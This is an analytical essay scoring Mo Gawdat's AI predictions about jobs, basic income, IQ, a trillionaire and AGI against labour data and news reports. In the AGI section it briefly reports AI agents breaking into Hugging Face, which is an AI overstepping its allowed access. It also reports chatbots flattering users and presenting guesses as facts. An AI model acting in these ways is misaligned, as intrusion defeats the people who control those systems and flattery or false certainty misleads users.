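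He does not worry that people on UBI would have no purpose. "We defined our purpose as work. That's a capitalist lie," he said (also quoted in HR Grapevine, 2025). Pilot schemes give some reassurance about motivation. Fortune (2026) reported that participants, usually on low incomes, spent more on basic needs and on other people, and kept working. But jobs were still available to them, so the pilots cannot show how people would live without any. The economist Ioana Marinescu told the magazine that UBI could be a pragmatic response to AI, since nobody knows how many people will lose their jobs or for how long, and unemployment insurance depends on having worked before.

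Paying for a basic income is harder than Gawdat suggests. In 2025 he proposed moving money from weapons, and said that 10 to 12% of the world's $2.71 trillion in military spending could end extreme poverty. A basic income for everyone would cost much more. Dividing all $2.71 trillion equally would give each person on Earth about $330 a year, and dividing the American share among Americans would give each of them less than $3,000.

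In the 2023 interview, Gawdat wanted to raise the money differently, through a 98% tax on AI businesses that would support the people they displaced. He later spoke of 70 or 80%, compared with 17% for a company that makes soap. Bartlett said he would simply move to Dubai. "You're right," Gawdat replied. "Did I ever say we have an answer to this?" He also expected companies to avoid the tax by calling their AI something else.

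Bill Gates has suggested a milder version of the idea, a tax on AI to slow how quickly firms replace people (Combs, 2026, *Bill Gates wants jobs reserved for humans amid AI boom*). A tax that only slows replacement can be much lower than 98%, but companies could still move abroad to avoid it, and governments would still have to decide what counts as AI.

### What has happened to jobs

The best-known evidence for Gawdat's view comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do, then used monthly records of millions of workers from ADP, a large American payroll company, to track employment in each age group from before ChatGPT's launch until July 2025. They compared workers within the same firm to avoid mistaking a company's bad year for an effect of AI.

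Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to the least exposed. Employment of young software developers fell nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them.

These results support Gawdat on entry-level jobs. They also fit his view that the best workers will last longest, if experience is a rough guide to skill. It is less certain that AI was the cause, because technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic, then cut back as interest rates rose, around the time ChatGPT appeared. The economists still found the pattern when they left technology firms out, which makes that explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

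Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab found no broad disruption across the American workforce in *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025). They calculated what share of workers would have to change occupation to restore the mix from when ChatGPT launched, and compared this with the early years of computers and the internet. Thirty-three months after the launch, the mix was changing only slightly faster than it had in the internet's early years, and the trend had begun before ChatGPT.

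Both findings can be true. If young people in the most exposed occupations made up 2% of the workforce, a 13% fall in their employment would remove about a quarter of 1% of all jobs. That would hardly show in a measure of the whole economy but would matter a lot to new graduates. In March 2026, economists at Anthropic similarly found no clear rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers, but some sign that employers were hiring fewer young people into those jobs. Unemployment in the United States was 4.3% in August 2025, the month of Gawdat's interview, and stayed below 5% through the following winter.

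Employers expect worse. In a survey by the consultancy Mercer, 99% of chief executives expected AI to reduce headcount within two years, according to IBTimes UK's *99% of CEOs Expect AI Layoffs by 2028* (2026). The figure doesn't show how many jobs they expect to cut. According to HR Grapevine, 47% of employers want to move workers from declining roles into new ones.

AI leaders disagree about job losses. *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative* (Mousicos, 2026) reported in June that Microsoft's AI chief had become the latest to retreat from claims about automating white-collar work. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop neural networks, still thought in August that mass unemployment was coming (Fore, 2026, *‘Godfather of AI’ says billionaires like Elon Musk are right*).

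Gawdat was surprisingly mild about the present when he spoke in Barcelona in September 2026. According to Techblog, he said that jobs were not disappearing in the way headlines claimed. He said companies had so far mainly replaced call-centre workers, and several had lost money and customers and brought people back. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is one example. Burleigh listed it among the firms that had cut staff or stopped hiring because of AI, but it had already started recruiting human agents again in May 2025.

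This is hard to reconcile with his statement to Bartlett a year earlier that it looked as if AI was already replacing half of the paralegals, financial analysts, graphic designers and call-centre agents. He has not withdrawn his forecasts, though, and the Stanford and Yale data end before the far more capable agents of 2026 arrived. The data show that job losses had not yet reached the scale he described, but they do not rule out such losses later.

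### The furlough prediction

In June 2023 Gawdat said universal basic income was much closer than people thought, and that he expected "furlough with AI within the next year". He was referring to the furlough schemes of the Covid pandemic. Under Britain's scheme, the government paid 80% of the wages of employees who had no work to do, up to a limit. It covered 8.9 million jobs at its peak in May 2020.

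The prediction was wrong. By June 2024 no government had set up such a scheme for AI, and few workers would have needed one. American unemployment had risen only from 3.6% to 4.1% in the year since he spoke. Furlough would also be a poor remedy for the job losses he describes, because it keeps workers employed until their jobs resume, and he does not expect these jobs to return.

Retraining or a basic income would suit his scenario better, and governments have begun to talk about both. In January 2026 Jason Stockwood, Britain's investment minister, suggested retraining and some form of basic income for people in industries that AI wipes out, though this was not government policy.

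## How have his dated predictions turned out, and what do critics say?

The furlough forecast was easy to score because Gawdat named an event and gave a deadline. Many of his other predictions include only an event or only a deadline, so scoring them fairly requires some rules.

### The scoring rule

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2023) marks his own dated predictions green if he was exactly right, red if he was too pessimistic and blue if he was too optimistic. Gawdat has published nothing similar, so the table below is based on what he said on Bartlett's podcast in June 2023 and August 2025, and on the programme notes for June 2026.

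Where he said "a few months", the deadline is the end of that year, and for a 2026 forecast it is 31 December. A prediction counts as true if the event happened on the plainest reading of his words. Predictions he softened with "could" still count. A prediction is "too vague" if no event could settle it.

| Prediction | Made | Deadline | What would count as true | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will "redefine the way the world is" in 2025 or 2026 | 2023 | End of 2026 | AI transforms ordinary life for most people | Partly right |
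| AI is likelier than climate change to disrupt the whole planet within two years | 2023 | June 2025 | Nothing, as he only compared two likelihoods | Too vague |
| GPT-5 could come within a few months | 2023 | End of 2023 | OpenAI releases it | Wrong |
| GPT could soon have an IQ of 1,600 | 2023 | End of 2023 | A model ten times as capable as GPT-4 | Wrong |
| Furlough because of AI within a year | 2023 | June 2024 | A government scheme | Wrong |
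| Bartlett will interview an AI within two years | 2023 | June 2025 | An AI is a guest on the show | Probably wrong |
| Machines will be a billion times smarter than people | 2023 | 2045 (2049 in the book) | No agreed measure exists | Not yet due |
| AGI by 2026 at the latest | 2025 | End of 2026 | AI matches people at nearly all mental work | Partly right |
| A trillionaire before 2030 through AI investments | 2025 | End of 2029 | Someone's fortune passes $1 trillion, mainly because of AI | Right on the date, partly right on the cause |
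| Escalating signs of dystopia in 2026 | 2025 | End of 2026 | He gave no measure | Too vague |
| A clear slide in 2027 | 2025 | End of 2027 | He gave no measure | Not yet due |
| People could borrow 4,000 IQ points from AI in three years | 2025 | August 2028 | No such test exists | Not yet due |
| Society could make iPhones out of thin air in 10 to 12 years | 2025 | 2035 to 2037 | Someone does it | Not yet due |
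| 30% of jobs will disappear by 2027 | 2026 | End of 2027 | Employment falls by about 30% | Not yet due |

All the clear misses are in the same direction: Gawdat expected things too soon.

The forecast about 30% of jobs should be the easiest to check, but two accounts of it differ. It comes from the programme notes of The Diary Of A CEO, while the published summary of the same episode limits the 30% to certain sectors and gives 2028 as the date. Applied to all US jobs, the forecast would mean losing nearly 50 million, more than five times as many as in the Great Recession.

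Gawdat's forecast of upheaval by 2025 or 2026 was partly right. More than a billion people use AI, and it has greatly changed programming and mathematics, but most people's working lives look much as they did in 2023. Gawdat seems to agree. Techblog reported that he told an audience in Barcelona in September 2026 that the news was full of claims that agents would do everything, while real uses in business were rare. He now expects the world to become unrecognisable by the end of 2027, a year later than he originally forecast.

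### GPT-5, IQ points and the AI guest

In June 2023 Gawdat put ChatGPT's IQ at 155 and Einstein's at 160. He said GPT-4 was ten times smarter than GPT-3.5, which was only months older, and that another tenfold jump would mean an IQ of 1,600. At that point, he said, people would understand the machine no better than the dullest person understands relativity. He called this "a true singularity" and thought it might be a few months away.

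OpenAI released GPT-5 more than two years later, on 7 August 2025, three days after the date The Singju Post gives for his second interview. GPT-5 was clearly better than GPT-4 at programming and mathematics, but people had no trouble understanding it.

Gawdat's calculation was wrong from the start because IQ scores only rank people against each other and can't be multiplied. If GPT-4 had an IQ of 155 and was ten times smarter than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, then GPT-3.5 had an IQ of about 15, yet it could write a passable essay. The average IQ is set at 100 and most scores are within 15 points of it, so the highest score among eight billion people would be about 195, and a score of 1,600 has no meaning.

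The prediction of a 4,000-point IQ boost by August 2028 has the same problem. In August 2025, Gawdat thought AI lent him 50 to 80 IQ points, because he could now hold his own with people he had known who were that much cleverer. By June 2026, according to the programme notes, the boost had reached 400 points. On these figures the prediction is well ahead of schedule, since the boost grew at least fivefold in ten months and needs to grow another tenfold by the deadline. But he can't have checked the 400-point figure by comparing himself with other people, because no one's IQ is 400 points higher than his.

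His underlying claim that people are getting more help from AI very fast is reasonable. But the time people save, or the new tasks they can finish, would measure that help better than IQ does.

In the 2023 episode, Gawdat also offered to bet that Bartlett would interview an AI within two years. When they met again in August 2025, two months after the deadline, they talked at length about whether AI would replace podcasters. Neither mentioned any AI guest on the show, which suggests there hadn't been one. Chatbots could hold a spoken conversation by then, so Bartlett could easily have interviewed one. Gawdat was right about the technology's abilities but probably overestimated how much a successful host would want an AI as a guest.

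### The trillionaire

In August 2025, Gawdat said, "I can guarantee you that someone will be a trillionaire." He expected "a new Elon Musk or Larry Ellison" to get there before 2030 through AI investments. Musk himself became the first trillionaire ten months later, when his rocket company, SpaceX, went public on 12 June 2026. Its shares closed just below $161, which valued the company at $2.1 trillion, according to AP's *Musk becomes first trillionaire as SpaceX stock soars in debut* (2026).

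The date was less bold than it sounds. Musk was already worth roughly $400 billion when Gawdat spoke, so he needed growth of about 23% a year to reach a trillion by the end of 2029. Informa Connect Academy, a training company, had forecast in 2024 that he would get there by 2027. Gawdat also said he thought the world already had many trillionaires whom nobody knew about, which would mean his prediction had already come true.

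AI's share of the trillion is harder to determine. Shah (2026) notes in *SpaceX IPO makes Elon Musk the world's first trillionaire* that SpaceX had recently merged with xAI, Musk's AI company. The reported terms valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, so AI made up a fifth of the combined company's value. Musk owned about 42% of the company, according to The Dallas Express' *Elon Musk Becomes World’s First Trillionaire As SpaceX IPO Soars On Nasdaq*. His stake was worth about $880 billion at the closing price, so he needed another $120 billion from Tesla and his other assets to pass $1 trillion.

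If xAI still accounted for a fifth of the price, it contributed about $175 billion to his fortune. Without it, he would have needed nearly $300 billion from elsewhere, so AI may well have determined whether he became a trillionaire that day. But he already had most of the money, as Washington Examiner's *SpaceX becomes largest IPO, making Elon Musk the first trillionaire* (2026) put his fortune at $813 billion before the flotation.

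Counting only xAI probably understates AI's role. AP reported that investors were also betting on data centres in orbit, which would mostly run AI, and Tesla's share price depends heavily on hopes for driverless cars and robots. But SpaceX also has a large satellite internet business and launches more rockets than anyone else. Fortune (2026) also pointed to investors' faith in Musk himself, since enough of them consider him "a sort of miracle man". So AI was a large part of the cause, but Gawdat had described someone whose fortune came from AI, and Musk made much of his from rockets and cars.

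### Has AGI arrived?

Gawdat has given several dates for AGI. In 2022 he expected a machine to do everything better than people by 2029. In August 2025 he told Bartlett that in 2023 he had forecast AGI for 2027, but now expected it by 2026 at the latest. Later in the conversation he said he had always predicted 2025 or 2026, and then that his own AGI had already happened: "Everything I can do, they can do better." He gave no date for AGI in their 2023 episode, so if he predicted 2027 that year, he did so elsewhere.

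Gawdat's dates for AGI still varied in 2026. According to the programme notes for June, he said that AGI had arrived. *Ex-Google X Executive Warns of Imminent Global Disruption from AI*, an AI-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor from the same month, reports that he warned it could arrive by 2027.

These statements conflict less if he means different things by AGI. In Barcelona he said that for most purposes AI only has to beat the average colleague, which he thought it already did, rather than all humans at everything. OpenAI's charter (2018) instead defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind call a system "competent" AGI if it is at least as good as the median skilled adult at a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

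By late 2026 the best models were better than people at some of the hardest mental work, including parts of mathematics. They could also work together in large numbers on a difficult task, as the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did.

Reliability was the obvious weakness. According to Techblog, Gawdat complained in Barcelona that ChatGPT still flattered people in every answer. Models also still sometimes presented guesses as facts. A colleague who did either of these things would need constant checking. Robots also remain slow and clumsy at delicate work.

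| Definition of AGI | Reached by December 2026? |
|---|---|
| Better than Gawdat at everything he can do (Gawdat, 2025) | Yes, by his own account |
| Better than the average colleague (Gawdat, 2026) | Largely, for work done on a computer |
| At least as good as the median skilled adult at a wide range of non-physical tasks (Google DeepMind) | Probably |
| Highly autonomous and better than humans at most economically valuable work (OpenAI) | No, as so much of that work is physical |
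| Better than humans at everything (Gawdat, 2025) | No |

If AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental work, the best systems are close, and their unreliability is the main reason not to call them AGI. It is therefore fair to call his forecast of 2026 partly right. His claim that AGI had already happened in August 2025 was much weaker. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) compared models with a well-educated adult across ten mental abilities. GPT-5 scored just under 60% overall, and zero for storing new long-term memories.

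### Was Scary Smart "shockingly accurate"?

Gawdat began the August 2025 interview by calling his book "shockingly accurate" and said he didn't know how he had predicted those things. He wrote it in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, and its broad claims have held up. Companies and countries have raced each other, the machines have become far more capable, and people have misused them.

He was also early to the subject. When he first came on the show to promote the book, Bartlett asked his researchers to prepare questions about happiness instead, because he thought nobody cared about AI. Gawdat exaggerates a little when he says no media outlet wanted to hear about AI in 2021, since *The Times* interviewed him that year.

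But the three inevitables were fairly safe predictions. AI was already in wide use by 2020, and bad things happen with every powerful technology. The book's riskier claims have done less well or can't be judged yet. Gawdat has moved the opening scene from 2055 to 2037, and nobody can measure a billionfold gain in intelligence. The book's remedy also overstates how much ordinary users shape an AI's values.

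One of his best predictions came after the book. In the 2023 episode of Diary of a CEO, he said ChatGPT could only build a little on the best of what people had written, but "very soon they'll come up with things we've never found out." Three years later, language models were solving famous problems in mathematics, though many people had doubted they would ever discover anything new. The prediction was specific and came true, but it is not in the table because he set no deadline.

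### Compared with other forecasters

Most forecasters made the opposite mistake to Gawdat's and expected too little, as the writer Benjamin Todd concluded in October 2026. Experts' long-range forecasts have since moved towards Gawdat's. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2022, the combined forecast was an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2059. In the survey a year later, that date was 2047. Gawdat's own date in 2022 was 2029, which looks much more plausible than 2059 after the progress of 2026.

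Gawdat's record is closer to that of the people who run AI companies. They missed deadlines too, as the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy pointed out in January in *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* (2026). Musk had said that chatbots would become smarter than humans in 2025. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that fully autonomous AIs would enter the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had said that AI would write 90% of all code by the end of it. None of this had happened by then. Eleven months later, AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so at least Amodei's prediction looks premature rather than wrong.

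He therefore predicted the direction and general speed of change better than many experts, but did badly on what would happen within a year or two. The difference matters to anyone who follows his advice. A government that began planning for job losses in 2023 because of him would have lost little by starting early, but people who took his suggestion to wait a couple of years before having children would have heard him say in 2025 that a dystopia of 12 to 15 years was under way.

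### Critics and replies

Serious criticism of Gawdat's forecasting is scarce. Reviewers of *Scary Smart* mostly disputed its remedy, and news outlets mostly repeated his 2025 forecast without testing it. Gizmodo's *The World Will Enter a 15-Year AI Dystopia in 2027* added examples of harm, including a 456% rise in crypto scams over a year, which the analysis firm TRM Labs linked to deepfakes. Such figures show that criminals already use AI, but they give no reason to expect a turning point in 2027. MediaPost's *How Digital Ads Survive An AI-Created Short-Term Dystopia* accepted the forecast and discussed what it would mean for advertisers.

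The most relevant criticism comes from the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz, though she does not name Gawdat. In *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced* (2026), she advises people who hear any alarming forecast from a technology executive to ask who benefits if others believe it, and whether the number comes from data or "out of thin air". She calls humanity's record of predicting disruptive technological events abysmal.

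Gawdat does poorly on Véliz's question about data because he has never shown how he arrived at 12 to 15 years. The evidence on his motives is mixed. He has a new book, a documentary and an AI start-up to promote, and frightening forecasts attract an audience. But he left Google in 2018, and predicting a dystopia is an odd way to sell AI. He also gives listeners much the same advice as Véliz, telling them to follow the money and ask "What's in it for the person speaking?" In Barcelona he applied this advice to AGI, saying that the constant talk about AGI mainly serves the valuations of companies such as OpenAI, which need to raise enormous sums.

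Véliz also argues that a prediction can be a command in disguise. In *Beware the AI Prophets*, a podcast episode from The Maybe, she describes how people who believe a forecast make it come true by buying the product and reorganising their companies. This is a serious problem for Gawdat's second dilemma, because a general who believes that every rival will inevitably hand its weapons to AI has a good reason to do it first.

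Dismissing every alarming forecast would also be a mistake, since people who expected little from AI have mostly been wrong. But their errors don't refute Véliz, because company leaders help decide what gets built and when.

She recommends preparing rather than predicting, and Gawdat partly agrees. In 2023 he told governments to prepare for mass job losses however long they took to arrive. In Barcelona he advised companies to drop their five-year plans and try several AI tools side by side.

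Gawdat's main defence is that he does not claim to know. "Anyone that tells you they can predict the future is arrogant," he told Bartlett in 2025. His reason was that AI had never moved so fast. He also urged listeners to question everything, including what he had just said. Yet in the same conversation he guaranteed that there would be a trillionaire and said the dystopia would last "exactly" 12 to 15 years.

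He could resolve the contradiction by attaching probabilities to his dates, as the best entrants in forecasting contests do. Someone who gives a 60% chance of a slide in 2027 admits to being unsure, but others can still check, over many forecasts, whether events given a 60% chance happen about 60% of the time. Gawdat has rarely done this, and the few probabilities he has given are extreme: zero for killer robots in the streets, and 98% for the idea that we live in a simulation.
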